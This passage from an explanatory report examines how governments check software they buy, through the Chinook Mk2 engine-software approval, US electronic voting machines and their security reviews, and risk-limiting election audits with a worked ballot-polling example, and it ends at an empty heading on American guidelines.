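These categories affect who can check a product. Officials with unlimited or government-purpose rights can send source code to an independent laboratory. If they have only restricted rights, they must rely mostly on their own staff and a few kinds of support contractor, which is a serious limit if nobody on the staff has the skills to check the code.

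The Department of Defense warns that even unlimited rights are no use until the supplier delivers the material. If a contract lists only the compiled program for delivery, officials have no source code to send to a laboratory. Officials have to order the source code in a usable format, along with the tools needed to build it.

GAO's 2025 audit of five weapon programmes found that they had received thousands of items, but that three had no full-time reviewer. The fighter programme's two reviewers rejected about 80 per cent of deliveries because of improper labels. Checking labels doesn't show whether the code works, but it helps verification because a wrong label can stop the government from sending code to an outside laboratory until it wins a dispute with the supplier.

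GAO was mainly concerned with maintenance, and a drawing that is good enough for repairing a part may provide no evidence that software is safe. The United States also has a source of evidence that does not depend on data rights. The law requires operational tests, in which users try the equipment under realistic conditions, before full production of major weapons such as the F-35 fighter.

### The engine software that Boscombe Down would not approve

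The Chinook Mk2 was an upgrade of the RAF's existing fleet. It had a new computer system for controlling the engines, Full Authority Digital Electronic Control (FADEC). The Aircraft and Armament Experimental Establishment at Boscombe Down, an airfield in Wiltshire, was responsible for testing the aircraft.

Boscombe Down could only advise. According to *The Mull of Kintyre Review* (Philip, Forsyth and colleagues, 2011), a senior ministry official called the Controller Aircraft approved each new type for military use, and an RAF commander then authorised it for service.

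In 1993 the contractor EDS-Scicon started to examine the FADEC code and gave up because it was finding so many anomalies. It had found 485 in less than a fifth of the code, according to Computer Weekly's *Chinook report slams flawed MoD procurement methods*. If the rest was similar, the whole program contained more than 2,400. Somebody has to investigate each anomaly to find out whether it is a dangerous fault.

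In a memo on 30 September 1993, Boscombe Down explained why it refused to recommend release, describing one flaw as "positively dangerous". Computer Weekly published the memo in *Chinook Mk2* (2010). The magazine also told the Public Accounts Committee that the assessors had advised a rewrite of the software, and that the ministry was taking legal action against the suppliers over the software's design while bringing it into service. Computer Weekly was campaigning for a new inquiry, so its choice of documents was hardly neutral, but the official review agrees on the central point that Boscombe Down could not verify the software and considered the risk unquantifiable.

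The Controller Aircraft, Sir Donald Spiers, approved the Mk2 anyway on 9 November 1993, but he imposed the precautions the assessors had recommended in case it flew. These included extra checks before take-off and an instruction to land as soon as possible if an engine behaved oddly. He also limited the aircraft's weight to 18 tonnes, against a design maximum of 24.5, so that it could land safely on one engine. These precautions made an engine failure less dangerous but provided no evidence of how likely the software was to cause one.

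The Mk3's restrictions meant that crews didn't have to trust its displays, but they also made the aircraft useless. The Mk2's crews had to rely on the engine software on every flight, but the RAF got a usable helicopter, which it badly needed. Philip and colleagues describe the transition to the Mk2 as "fraught and to some degree chaotic", with older aircraft leaving for the upgrade and coming back late. In terms of Aghion and Tirole's model, the ministry knew more than a buyer that approves blindly, but refusing the Mk2 would have left it with too few helicopters.

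The ministry said in its defence that the upgrade had arrived on time and under budget and had exceeded the RAF's original requirement. The National Audit Office had found no significant effect on the aircraft's acceptance. The Public Accounts Committee was not persuaded, and in 2000 it criticised how the ministry had specified and tested the software, objected that nobody had independently verified it, and pointed out that limits on the helicopter's load had lasted four and a half years.

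The Mk2 received full approval in September 1998, after the manufacturer had updated the software. The ministry raised the weight limit to the design maximum based on a statistical analysis of the aircraft's operation. It had gained from years of flying some of the confidence that the code analysis had not provided, but crews and passengers bore the risk during those years.

### The Mull of Kintyre crash

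On 2 June 1994, seven months after the Mk2's first approval, one of the aircraft flew into a hillside on the Mull of Kintyre in Scotland. All 29 people on board died, including 25 members of Northern Ireland's security and intelligence community.

The RAF's board of inquiry could not establish a definite cause but thought the most likely one was that the crew had chosen too slow a climb to clear the high ground. Two senior officers who reviewed its report found both pilots grossly negligent. RAF rules allowed that finding against dead aircrew only where there was "absolutely no doubt whatsoever". A Scottish sheriff later could not determine the cause, and committees of both houses of Parliament concluded that the evidence did not justify the finding of negligence. In 2011 Philip and colleagues recommended setting the finding aside, and the government did so.

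There is little evidence on whether the software played any part in the crash. The helicopter had no voice or data recorder, and fire damaged most of the wreckage. The investigator who examined it found signs that both engines were working normally, and no evidence of a fault that could have contributed, except possibly one in an altimeter. But he stressed that he could not confirm that the aircraft had been in working order. In *NAO report puts software at the heart of Chinook debate*, Collins also reports no evidence that software caused the crash, but notes that the board accepted that the pilots could have faced a technical problem that left no trace.

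Critics have focused on the approval itself. The campaign site *Chinook ZD576 Mull of Kintyre 2 June 1994* argues that the RAF falsely assured its pilots that the Mk2 had met the airworthiness rules, and points out that Boscombe Down stopped flying its own Mk2 the day before the crash. Philip and colleagues consider such pauses normal in a test programme. They say the suspension did not invalidate the existing approval, and that Boscombe Down resumed test flying in October without asking for new limits.

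In November 2025 a member of Parliament asked the ministry why it had accepted the engine software without verification. The minister, Louise Sandher-Jones, replied by referring to two pages of the 2011 review, according to Parallel Parliament's *Chinook Helicopters* (2025). Those pages describe Boscombe Down's failure to verify the software and the approval that followed. They list the precautions but do not explain why the ministry thought them sufficient.

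It is fairer to judge the approval by what officials knew in November 1993 than by the crash, which cannot settle whether the approval was reasonable. They had a refusal from their assessors, an abandoned code review and a shortage of helicopters, and the precautions addressed only part of the assessors' concern. Nobody has found evidence that the software failed on the day of the crash, but even if it worked perfectly, officials had exposed crews to a risk that their own experts could not measure.

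A clause on source code could have helped with the Mk3 but would have done little for the Mk2, because a contractor had already read part of the code and the assessors had no power to stop the release. Britain later created an independent regulator for military air safety, the Military Aviation Authority (MAA), which began work in April 2010. The MAA External Audit Panel traces the regulator's creation to a report on a different aircraft, the Nimrod. The Ministry of Defence (2022) told the Public Accounts Committee that the RAF's new Chinooks will need certification under the regulator's rules, starting from a design certificate that Boeing completes. Parallel Parliament records that in October 2025 a minister linked a certification risk for the first batch to the need for timely information sharing.

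## Voting machines: money and deadlines before a testing programme

Britain's Ministry of Defence had its own testers at Boscombe Down to warn it about the Chinook Mk2's software. Few of the American states and counties that bought computerised voting machines after 2002 had comparable testers. Congress had promised them a federal commission that would write standards and certify machines, but they received money for new machines years before the commission could certify any.

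President George W. Bush signed the Help America Vote Act on 29 October 2002. Two years earlier, the presidential election had depended on a count in Florida in which officials struggled to read half-punched ballot cards. The Congressional Research Service's *The Help America Vote Act of 2002 (HAVA)* (2026) notes that mechanical lever machines could jam and left no paper from which anyone could reconstruct the votes.

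The Act offered states money to replace both kinds of machine. It also set requirements for every voting system used in a federal election from 1 January 2006. Voters had to be able to correct mistakes, for instance, and each polling place needed at least one machine accessible to people with disabilities. One way to comply was to buy a *direct-recording electronic* machine, which Balzarotti, Banks and colleagues (2008) describe as a device, usually with a touch screen, that records the voter's choices. In many early models, memory held the only record of each vote, so a software fault could change the result and leave no other record for a recount.

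The Act's accuracy requirement was a maximum error rate taken from federal standards issued in 1990. That maximum limits accidental miscounts but barely addresses deliberate tampering.

### Seven months to pay, six years to certify

The first payments were quick. By 31 May 2003 the General Services Administration, the federal government's property and purchasing agency, had sent the states about $650 million, including $300 million to 30 states to replace punch-card and lever machines. The new Election Assistance Commission should have had its four members by 26 February 2003, but according to its *Annual Report Fiscal Year 2003*, the president did not appoint them until 13 December.

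Because of the delay, the commission also lost most of its budget. The Act allowed it up to $10 million a year, but Congress gave it $1.2 million for 2004. In the same year Congress appropriated almost $1.5 billion for payments to the states. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency that was supposed to help write the guidelines and assess test laboratories, got nothing for that work. The commission could not have rented an office without a waiver from the General Services Administration.

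The Act had also authorised $30 million for research into better machines and trials of new ones. The first money for either purpose came in 2009, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Election Assistance Commission (EAC)* (2026).

In April 2004 the commissioners warned Congress that, without money for guidelines, states would have to buy machines that nobody had tested to professional standards. Some states had already started buying, while others were waiting for the guidelines.

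| Date | Event | Federal money by then |
|---|---|---|
| 29 October 2002 | The Act becomes law | None |
| 31 May 2003 | The first payments have reached the states | About $650 million paid |
| 13 December 2003 | The president appoints the commissioners, more than nine months late | About $650 million paid |
| November 2004 | First deadline for replacing punch-card and lever machines | At least $1.5 billion paid or approved |
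| December 2005 | The commission adopts its first guidelines | At least $2.2 billion paid |
| 1 January 2006 | The Act's requirements for voting systems take effect | At least $2.2 billion paid |
| January–February 2007 | The certification programme starts, and the commission accredits two laboratories | At least $2.2 billion paid |
| 6 February 2009 | The commission certifies its first voting system | At least $2 billion spent by the states |

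The 2004 figure includes $861 million that the U.S. Election Assistance Commission (2004) approved for 25 states in June. By December 2004, these later payments came to more than $1.5 billion, on top of the first $650 million, according to the commission's minutes. The last row comes from a report to Congress in which the commission found that states had spent 67 per cent of nearly $3 billion by the end of 2007. States spent some of the money on voter-registration databases, training and other improvements, but 64 per cent of their 2007 spending went on voting systems.

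Waiting could cost a state money, because any state that accepted replacement money had to get rid of all its punch-card and lever machines by the November 2004 election or return some of it. States could apply to move the deadline to the first election after 1 January 2006, but the guidelines came out only in December 2005, far too late for anyone to build and test a machine that met them. Congress eventually moved the deadline to the first election after 1 November 2010, by which time most of the money had gone.

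The first certification came six years and three months after the Act was signed, five years and eight months after the end of the first payments, and just over three years after the date when machines had to meet the Act's requirements. These figures describe the federal programme, and each county had its own lag. A county that signed for touch-screen machines from Diebold, one of the largest makers, in June 2003 would have waited more than six years for a federal certificate. The U.S. Election Assistance Commission's *EAC Certified Voting Systems* dates the first certificate for that company, by then renamed Premier, to 6 August 2009, for a newer version of the system.

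Certification was slow even after the laboratories were ready. NIST's approval of the first two, iBeta and SysTest, became public on 18 January 2007, according to Computerwoche's *Feds to let two firms test e-voting machines*. GAO's *Federal Program for Certifying Voting Systems Needs to Be Further Defined* (2008) reports that by May 2008 manufacturers had submitted twelve systems, but the commission had approved test plans for only two and received only one report of results. The commission had no standard set of tests, so each laboratory designed its own, and the commission's reviewers read the requirements more strictly than the laboratories did. Officials told GAO that many requirements in the standards were vague. MicroVote's system, the first to be certified, took almost 18 months.

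Eighteen states had been relying on the commission to certify systems for the 2008 elections. When they learned that it would not, some decided to reuse their 2006 machines. Others planned to upgrade without certification or to drop the legal requirement for it. The states could not postpone the elections until testing was finished, so they had little choice but to rubber-stamp the machines, in Aghion and Tirole's sense.

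The commission tried to ensure that the running program matched the source code. Before a system could be certified, representatives of the laboratory and the manufacturer had to compile the approved code together and deposit the result. Counties could then compare their machines with the deposited copy. But in 2008 the commission had no proper repository. Officials told GAO they would keep the software on compact disks in fireproof filing cabinets and post copies to anyone who asked.

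### Laboratories that the manufacturers paid

Before 2007, the National Association of State Election Directors (NASED), a professional body, ran a national testing scheme for voting machines without federal money, according to the U.S. Election Assistance Commission's *Voting System Certification History*. NASED accredited private laboratories, and each manufacturer chose and paid one to test its machine against the federal standards of 1990 or 2002. If the machine passed, NASED declared it qualified.

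The tests covered basic functions, the accuracy of the count, and durability, such as resistance to heat and rough handling. Laboratories also read the manufacturer's code, largely to check whether it followed programming conventions. The 2002 standards exempted unmodified commercial software, such as the operating system, from this review. The standards did not require open-ended attempts to attack the machine, and the public did not see the laboratories' reports.

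For some properties, an independent check came before the purchase, so the lag was negative. This is evidence against the claim that governments usually buy first and check later. A county that bought a NASED-qualified machine could reasonably expect it to add up votes correctly in normal use, but it had much less reason to believe the machine was secure. In 2005, GAO described security weaknesses in voting systems, most of them in systems that NASED had qualified.

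A laboratory that depends on manufacturers for its income has a reason not to fail their products. It is hard to tell how much this mattered, because weak standards would also have let weak machines through, but the laboratories' work was uneven. In 2006 the commission refused to accredit Ciber, which had tested much of the country's voting software, because the company could not document that it had done all the required tests. In October 2008 the commission suspended SysTest, one of the first two laboratories it had accredited, for several months over similar failings.

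Under the federal programme, manufacturers still select the laboratory, as the U.S. Election Assistance Commission's *EAC Certifies MicroVote EMS 4.0 Voting System* (2009) shows, and still pay it. But the laboratory now reports failures directly to the commission, which approves the test plan and publishes the results. The source code stays secret under trade-secrets law, according to Route Fifty's *First labs get federal OK to certify voting equipment* (2007).

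### The Diebold code

The first thorough outside study of a widely used voting machine was possible because somebody left its source code on the internet. Bev Harris, a writer who campaigned against unverifiable voting machines, announced that she had found an archive of Diebold's code. Four computer scientists, mostly at Johns Hopkins and Rice universities, read the part that ran Diebold's AccuVote-TS touch-screen machine. *Analysis of an Electronic Voting System* (Kohno, Stubblefield and colleagues, 2004) describes 49,609 lines of code, the latest from April 2002. The researchers had neither a voting machine nor the code for the central computer that combined the results, but they compiled the program on ordinary Windows computers and confirmed that it was complete.

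The most serious finding was that the machine had no cryptographic way to tell a genuine voter card from a forged one. A poll worker gave each voter a plastic card, which the machine cancelled after one vote. But a voter could program a card at home that ignored the cancellation, then vote repeatedly without leaving a trace in the machine. Poll workers who compared the number of votes with the number of people who had signed in might notice the surplus, but they could not tell which votes were false.

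A forged card could also end voting on a machine early. When machines sent their results over a telephone line, neither end checked the other's identity, so an attacker in between could change the totals. Kohno and colleagues also found no sign that Diebold controlled what its programmers could add to the code. They argued that an outsider could have discovered the worst of these attacks without seeing the code, which weakens the usual case for keeping it secret.

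The study came out on 23 July 2003, and Diebold published its *Technical Response To The Johns Hopkins Study* (2003) two days later. The company objected that the researchers had studied an older version of the software, on a device it was not designed for, and knew little about how elections work. Election officials told The Washington Times (2003) that the researchers did not understand the safeguards in state and local systems.

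Maryland, which planned to spend $55.6 million on Diebold machines, hired the contractor SAIC to review them. SAIC (2003) made many of the same observations about the source code as the researchers but thought they had an incomplete picture of Maryland's procedures, which the researchers had acknowledged. *Report Raises Electronic Vote Security Issues* (Schwartz, 2003) reported that SAIC had found the system "at high risk of compromise", although safeguards could reduce the risk. The governor went ahead with the purchase and told Government Technology that, because of the report, Maryland's voters would have one of the safest election environments in the country.

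A second contractor, RABA Technologies, then attacked the machines as Maryland intended to use them in its March 2004 primary. Its *Trusted Agent Report Diebold AccuVote-TS Voting System* concluded that the whole system, including the state's procedures, contained "considerable security risks". RABA's team altered cards so that one person could vote more than once, and rearranged the ballot so that votes went to the wrong candidates. Kohno and colleagues cite this work and a separate review for Ohio as evidence that many of the flaws remained in newer versions.

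That answers Diebold's complaint about old software. The company's point about procedures was fairer, since a forged card is less useful when an alert official is watching. But these procedures depended on thousands of temporary poll workers, and RABA still found serious risks with Maryland's in place.

Maryland's lag on security was therefore only a matter of months. The checks worked, but a short lag does little good if the buyer has already decided, and the state bought the machines despite the bad results.

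### California and Ohio look inside

By 2007 some states were using their control rights to get access to voting machines and their source code. Debra Bowen, California's secretary of state and chief election official, could withdraw approval from any voting system in the state. For her "top-to-bottom review", Diebold, Hart InterCivic and Sequoia provided machines, documents and source code. The University of California ran the review under two computer scientists, Matt Bishop and David Wagner. Over about two months, some teams read the code and documents, others attacked working machines, and one tested whether voters with disabilities could use them.

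The attackers got past the security of all three systems. The team that read Diebold's code found that a malicious program could spread like a virus from one voting machine to the county's central computer, and from there to every other machine in the county.

Sequoia called the exercise an unrealistic worst case because experts had unlimited access for weeks. County officials added that the testers had ignored the locks, seals and staff that protect machines in a real election. They were right that the review did not measure how likely an attack was. But the virus weakens their argument, because a county would have to protect every machine to stop an attacker who needs to reach only one.

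On 3 August 2007 Bowen withdrew approval from all three systems and reapproved them with conditions. Polling places could generally have only one Diebold or Sequoia touch-screen machine, mainly for voters with disabilities, and officials had to hand-count the paper record of every vote cast on it. Hart's machines stayed in wider use under stricter security rules.

Ohio's secretary of state, Jennifer Brunner, ordered a similar study, EVEREST, which cost about $1.9 million in federal money. Patrick McDaniel of Pennsylvania State University led the academic team, which included colleagues from the University of Pennsylvania and a security company, WebWise. The team had source code and working machines from Hart, Premier and Election Systems & Software (ES&S), another large maker. Two companies outside the team ran separate tests. In December 2007 the academic team reported critical security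 failures in all three systems and concluded that the technical safeguards could not guarantee a trustworthy election.

ES&S strongly disagreed with some of the findings. Premier said that its newer products corrected the problems, and that nobody had documented a successful attack on an electronic voting system in the United States. The second point deserves some weight, since these machines had by then counted votes in many elections. But security is a credence good, meaning buyers can't easily judge its quality even after use, so the lack of documented attacks is only weak evidence against attacks that leave no trace.

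Both reviews showed that a state with a legal right to refuse a machine could obtain the evidence, and California showed that a state could act on it. But the counties had already bought the machines. Brunner wanted Ohio to replace its touch screens with paper ballots that scanners would count centrally. Cuyahoga County, which includes Cleveland, switched in time for the March 2008 primary, but most of Ohio's touch-screen counties kept what they had.

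### Why the machines stayed

GAO found that most systems used in November 2008 would be ones that NASED had qualified or that no national body had endorsed. The commission was not responsible for tracking faults in them, so counties had to deal with them largely by themselves. Maryland's legislature voted in 2007 to replace the Diebold machines with paper ballots and scanners, but funding delays kept the touch screens in use until 2016. Georgia used the same family of machines statewide from 2002 to 2019.

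Money was a large part of the reason. Congress had paid once, and most of the money went out before anyone had properly checked the machines' security. The states received no new federal funds between 2010 and 2018 (Boockvar and Sinha, 2023, *Utilization of HAVA Election Funding by States*). Even with money available, buying a system can take years, because the legislature often has to appropriate matching funds, officials have to invite and compare bids, and a losing company may challenge the award.

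Vacancies on the commission slowed the supply of better machines. It needs three members to adopt new guidelines, and it had fewer than three between December 2010 and January 2015. Nearly ten years passed between its first guidelines and their first update. Federal certification is still voluntary, but by July 2025, 41 states required some part of the federal testing programme. The commission has had no members since July 2026, so nobody can adopt new guidelines or accredit a laboratory, though its staff can still certify machines under existing rules.

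A state could wait, as New York did. Its law required federal certification, and it held back its money while it decided which machines to approve, according to Fox News' *1.3 billion in election equipment upgrade money unspent, new report says*. The Justice Department sued the state in 2006 for missing the Act's deadlines, and New Yorkers kept using lever machines until 2009. The state then switched to scanners for paper ballots, avoiding a generation of paperless touch screens.

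If every state had waited as New York did, more votes would have gone uncounted. The political scientist Charles Stewart estimated that improvements in equipment and procedures since 2000 saved about a million votes in the 2004 presidential election, while nobody has shown that an attack on these machines changed an American result. The strongest criticism of Congress is therefore that it sent out money before funding standards and testing. A few million dollars for that work in 2003 would have been tiny beside the $650 million already sent out, and might have steered much of the remaining money towards safer machines.

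### Ireland asks before the election

Ireland also bought its voting machines before getting an independent opinion on them, but it sought one before using them nationwide. The government ordered about 7,500 machines from the Dutch company Nedap and its partner Powervote. After trials in a few constituencies in 2002, it planned to use them throughout the country in the June 2004 local and European elections. Computer scientists and opposition politicians objected that the machines produced no paper record of each vote, and in March 2004 the government set up an independent Commission on Electronic Voting under a judge, Matthew Smith.

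The Irish commission reported within two months that it could not recommend the machines. The suppliers were still changing the software, so there was no final version to test. The commission had not received the full source code, and too little time remained for proper trials. Its experts also easily bypassed the security on the computer that prepared the election and counted the votes. The commission thought it was reason enough not to recommend the system for an election that nobody had shown it would work, but stressed that it had not found that the system would fail.

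Maryland had worse evidence about its machines but reached the opposite decision. One reason is that refusing was much easier for Ireland. Most of the country still voted with pencil and paper, and officials knew how to count the ballots by hand. Many American states had taken federal money on condition that they get rid of their old equipment.

A later report by the Irish commission, in July 2006, was more favourable to the hardware. It found that the voting machines would be suitable after fairly modest changes, but that the counting software needed replacing. In 2009 the government decided that the system was not worth more money. By then it had spent about €51 million, and storage and other costs took the total to roughly €55 million. A recycling company bought the machines in 2012 for about €70,000.

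## Elections: checking the count instead of the machine

The Irish commission would not recommend Nedap's machines because nobody had shown that they would work in an election. Showing this in advance would have meant verifying the software. When officials have a trustworthy paper record of each vote, they can more easily check whether the reported winner really won by reading some of the paper by hand, without learning anything about the program. The customs service could check its roster with a witness in much the same way, although a sample of ballots gives only a probability, not a proof.

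### Software independence

Ronald Rivest, a cryptographer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and John Wack of NIST named this idea in *On the notion of "software independence" in voting systems* (2006). They call a voting system software-independent if an unnoticed software fault cannot change an election result undetectably. A system does not meet this definition if an adversary who secretly replaced every program in it could change the winner without fear of detection.

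A system in which voters mark paper ballots and a scanner counts them is software-independent. A corrupt scanner can report false totals, but a hand count of the ballots would expose the error. Paperless touch screens, such as those Maryland and Georgia bought, are not software-independent, because a recount could only reread the machines' memory.

Rivest and Wack also distinguish voting systems by whether officials can correct an error. If the law treats the paper record as the official ballot, a hand count can replace the wrong result. If the paper can only reveal that an error occurred, the state may have to hold the election again.

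They doubted that better testing could do the same job. Some officials use *parallel testing*, in which they cast known votes on a few machines and check the totals. Rivest and Wack give the example of a machine that should have held 10,000 votes but had room for only 3,000. It lost 4,400 votes, and officials had to rerun part of the election. A parallel test would probably have missed the fault because testers rarely cast that many votes. Rivest (2008) points out in *On the notion of ‘software independence’ in voting systems* that malicious software might also distinguish a test from a real election.

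Software independence only makes a check possible. A state that scans paper ballots and never looks at them again still has a software-independent system by Rivest's definition, but it has not verified the count.

### A ballot-polling audit, step by step

According to *Auditing Indian Elections* (Mohanty, Akinyokun and colleagues, 2019), Philip Stark, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, introduced the *risk-limiting audit* in 2008. Auditors read randomly chosen ballots until they have strong evidence that a full hand count would confirm the winner. If they never get that evidence, they count every ballot by hand, and that count replaces the reported result.

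The simplest version is a *ballot-polling* audit. It needs the ballots, the reported result and a manifest, which lists how many ballots are in each box or batch so that auditors can pick ballots at random. The public should be able to watch the random selection. WSB-TV's *Georgia election 2026* (2026) describes one method, in which state employees rolled 20 ten-sided dice.

Suppose there are two candidates and the reported winner has 55 per cent of the valid votes, so s = 0.55. The state has set a risk limit of 5 per cent. The auditors keep a running product that starts at 1:

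- If a ballot shows a vote for the reported winner, they multiply the product by 2s, which is 1.1.
- If it shows a vote for the loser, they multiply by 2(1 − s), which is 0.9.
- If it shows no valid vote, they leave the product alone.

The auditors stop when the product reaches 20, which is 1 divided by the risk limit. If the first five ballots are for the winner, winner, loser, winner and loser, the product goes from 1 to 1.1, 1.21, 1.089, 1.198 and 1.078, so the auditors have learned very little. If the first 32 ballots were all for the winner, the audit would end. More realistically, 335 votes for the winner and 273 for the loser would bring the product to about 24.

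Blom, Stuckey and Teague (2019), in *RAIRE*, give a formula for the average number of ballots this takes if the report is right. With only two candidates and a risk limit of α, it is approximately

[ln(1/α) + ½ ln(2s)] / [s ln(2s) + (1 − s) ln(2(1 − s))]

For s = 0.55 and α = 0.05, this comes to about 608 ballots. Any one audit may need many more. *Bernoulli Ballot Polling* (2018) suggests initially drawing two to four times the average, which gives roughly a 90 per cent chance of finishing without a second draw.

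The number of ballots auditors need to check hardly depends on how many people voted. In 2008, 13.7 million Californians cast ballots for president, and Barack Obama received 61.1 per cent of the vote. Lindeman and Stark (2012) calculate that auditors could have confirmed his victory in the state, at a 10 per cent risk limit, with about 97 ballots. Lindeman, Stark and Yates, in *BRAVO*, put the median expected sample for 255 state-level presidential contests at 307 ballots.

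The auditors can stop at 20 because, if the candidates tied, the product has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever getting that high. In a tie, each sampled vote is equally likely to multiply the product by 1.1 or by 0.9, so on average the product stays the same. It behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with one dollar and plays a fair game. If more than one such gambler in 20 reached 20 dollars, their average holdings would exceed one dollar, which a fair game does not allow. If the reported winner lost, the chance of reaching 20 is even lower. Stark (2022) proves this formally in *ALPHA*, and the proof holds even if the auditors check the product after every ballot and stop as soon as they can.

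### What the risk limit means

A 5 per cent risk limit means that if the result is wrong, the audit has at most a 5 per cent chance of failing to correct it. It does not mean that the certified winner has a 5 per cent chance of having lost. If machines named the wrong winner in one contest in 1,000, audits with this limit would leave at most one wrong winner in 20,000 contests. An audit cannot overturn a correct result, provided that the paper is sound and the hand count accurate, because only a full hand count can change the winner.

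The limit holds whatever caused the error, including, according to Mohanty and colleagues, an attacker who knows exactly how the audit will work. It covers only who won, so the exact totals may still be slightly wrong.

### Close contests

Small margins make ballot polling expensive. These averages come from the same formula, with two candidates and a 5 per cent risk limit:

| Winner's reported share | Lead in percentage points | Average number of ballots |
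|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20 | 153 |
| 55% | 10 | 608 |
| 52.5% | 5 | 2,415 |
| 50.5% | 1 | About 60,000 |
| 50.1% | 0.2 | About 1.5 million |

Halving the winner's lead roughly quadruples the work of checking the count. In Georgia's 2020 presidential contest, Joe Biden led by about a quarter of a percentage point, and the state counted all of its roughly five million ballots by hand.

A *comparison audit* needs far fewer ballots than ballot polling. The voting system has to export a record of how it read each ballot, and auditors compare randomly chosen ballots with their records. For a 10 per cent risk limit, Lindeman and Stark put the number of ballots to check at 4.8 divided by the margin, as a share of all ballots cast, provided the auditors find no errors. A lead of one point would therefore take 480 ballots, whereas ballot polling would take about 46,000. But when Lindeman and Stark wrote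 in 2012, no federally certified system could export such records.

Ballot polling can also work poorly when the right candidate won but the reported shares are wrong. Suppose the winner's reported share is 60 per cent and the true share is 52. The auditors multiply by 1.2 for each vote for the winner and by 0.8 for each vote for the loser, and with so many votes for the loser the product tends to shrink. They would probably have to count every ballot to confirm the winner. Stark's newer method reduces this problem by estimating the winner's share from the ballots already drawn.

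### Practice in Colorado, Georgia and Texas

More than 50 Colorado counties held risk-limiting audits in 2017, as Blom and colleagues note, and most of the state's counties use the comparison method. Colorado is also well placed to get good paper records. In the November 2026 elections, its voters cast nearly 2.74 million ballots, nearly 95 per cent of them by mail (Brown, *Colorado certifies November election results; nearly 2.74 million ballots cast*, 2026). The secretary of state announced that the audit had found no discrepancies (Focal News, *Colorado's Post-Election Audit Confirms 2026 Midterm Results, Secretary of State Says*, 2026).

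Georgia's audit that month was much larger. Focal News' *Georgia's Largest-Ever Risk-Limiting Audit Confirms 2026 Midterm Results With 99.98% Match* (2026) reports that auditors hand-counted 600 batches containing 1,050,204 ballots to check 20 contests, with a 5 per cent risk limit. They checked some ballots for more than one contest, making about 1.54 million comparisons in total. Roughly 300 of these, or 0.02 per cent, differed from the machine count. Officials attributed the differences to normal hand-counting error.

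Georgia had to count so many ballots mainly because its audit compares totals for whole batches. If one ballot in a batch of 1,700 is wrong, people have to count the other 1,699 too, which makes the error no easier to find. Officials counted more than 231,000 ballot cards in Georgia's 2022 audit. Stark (2023) estimates that a method based on individual ballots would have needed about 1,300.

Texas held its first mandatory risk-limiting audit in November 2026, under a 2021 law. *Texas launches audit of Senate race results after Democratic sweep* (Radcliffe, 2026) reports that officials had five years of pilots before the audits became mandatory. Texas therefore departed from the usual pattern, since it had a tested method before requiring its use. But Stark introduced these audits six years after Congress had offered states money for new voting equipment, and paperless touch screens could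 not support them.

### When the paper is not good enough

If someone has added, removed or altered paper ballots, an audit may confirm the wrong winner even if the hand count is perfect. Lindeman and Stark therefore want officials to check seals, storage records and ballot numbers first, and warn that the audit "might be mere theater" unless that check produces convincing evidence.

This was one of the complaints in Colorado, where Republicans in six counties refused to certify the 2026 results. The refusals had no legal effect. Those in Boulder County objected that the audit covered only contests with wide margins, and that they could not verify the chain of custody, voters' signatures or the security of the software. "Certification implies confidence, and confidence requires verification," they wrote, quoted in Robinson (2026), *Republicans In Colorado refuse to certify midterm results*.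 One of them, David Brown, said he was not claiming evidence of wrongdoing.

They were right that an audit provides no evidence about contests it leaves out, and that custody of the ballots needs a separate check. Their point about software is weaker, because the audit of a contest works even if the software that counts the votes is insecure. But this doesn't extend to software that does other jobs. Rivest gives the example of electronic poll books, the lists officials use to sign voters in. If a poll book leaves no paper record, nobody can independently check that the number of ballots matches the number of voters.

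Ballots marked by a machine are less reliable evidence of voters' choices than ballots marked by hand. Most Georgians who vote in person use a touch screen that prints their choices as text and as a QR code, which the scanner reads. Auditors read the text, so they can catch a QR code that disagrees with it. But if the machine printed the wrong name in both places and the voter did not notice, the auditors would count the wrong vote.

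Rivest still considers such a system software-independent, assuming enough voters check their printouts, and adds that more voter education might be needed if they do not. Stark says machine-marked ballots cannot be a trustworthy record of what voters wanted. The evidence favours Stark. In a mock-election study published in 2020, University of Michigan researchers used machines that changed one vote on every printout. Without prompting, only about 7 per cent of participants told a poll worker. Even a voter who complains cannot easily prove that the machine made the mistake. Rivest and Wack acknowledge that a blind voter may have no independent check, because reading the printout aloud may require more software.

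After Georgia's June 2026 runoff, officials checked images of the ballots and traced every error to hand-marked ones, according to The Citizen's *New Georgia Audit Reveals Every Ballot Error Came from Hand-Marked Ballots* (2026). People make faint or ambiguous marks, which machine printing avoids. But officials cannot tell from a clear image whether the machine printed what the voter chose.

Many states do not have binding risk-limiting audits. Texas officials counted 16 states that already used them in 2026, and some other states check a fixed share of ballots. Lindeman and Stark describe a California law under which each county counted the ballots in 1 per cent of its precincts, whatever the margin. That may be far more than is needed to confirm a landslide and far too little to confirm a close result. An audit must also be able to lead to a full count that changes the result, or it can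 expose a wrong winner without correcting the outcome.

### The Netherlands and Germany return to paper

By 2006 about nine in ten Dutch voters used electronic machines, most of them paperless models from Nedap, which also supplied Ireland. The government had approved them under rules that barely covered deliberate tampering. That October a campaign group led by Rop Gonggrijp, a computer hacker, showed on national television that someone with a few minutes' access to a Nedap machine could swap its memory chips and control the count. The group also found that a nearby receiver could pick up radio signals from the machine that revealed how a person was voting.

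With a parliamentary election only weeks away, the government withdrew approval from machines made by another company, Sdu, because their radio signals threatened the secrecy of the vote. It let most towns use Nedap's machines with extra safeguards. In 2007 an independent commission recommended paper ballots, and the government withdrew the rules under which it had approved the machines. The campaigners had no legal power over the machines, but they had working ones and a method for testing them, and they found flaws that the official approval process had missed.

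About two million Germans voted on Nedap machines in the 2005 federal election, and two voters challenged the machines' use before the Federal Constitutional Court. On 3 March 2009 the court held that citizens must be able to check the essential steps of voting and counting reliably, without special technical knowledge. Voters could not do this because the machines stored votes only in electronic memory, and the court held that official tests of sample machines could not make up for it. The court found no evidence of wrong counts and let the election stand.

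The judgment still allowed electronic voting if people could check the result in some other way, such as with paper records. It is stricter than software independence in one respect, because Rivest accepts systems in which voters use cryptography to confirm that officials counted their votes, and few citizens could follow the mathematics. A ballot-polling audit is closer to what the court wanted, since anyone can watch the dice and multiply by 1.1, although understanding why 20 is enough takes some statistics.

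### American guidelines since 2006

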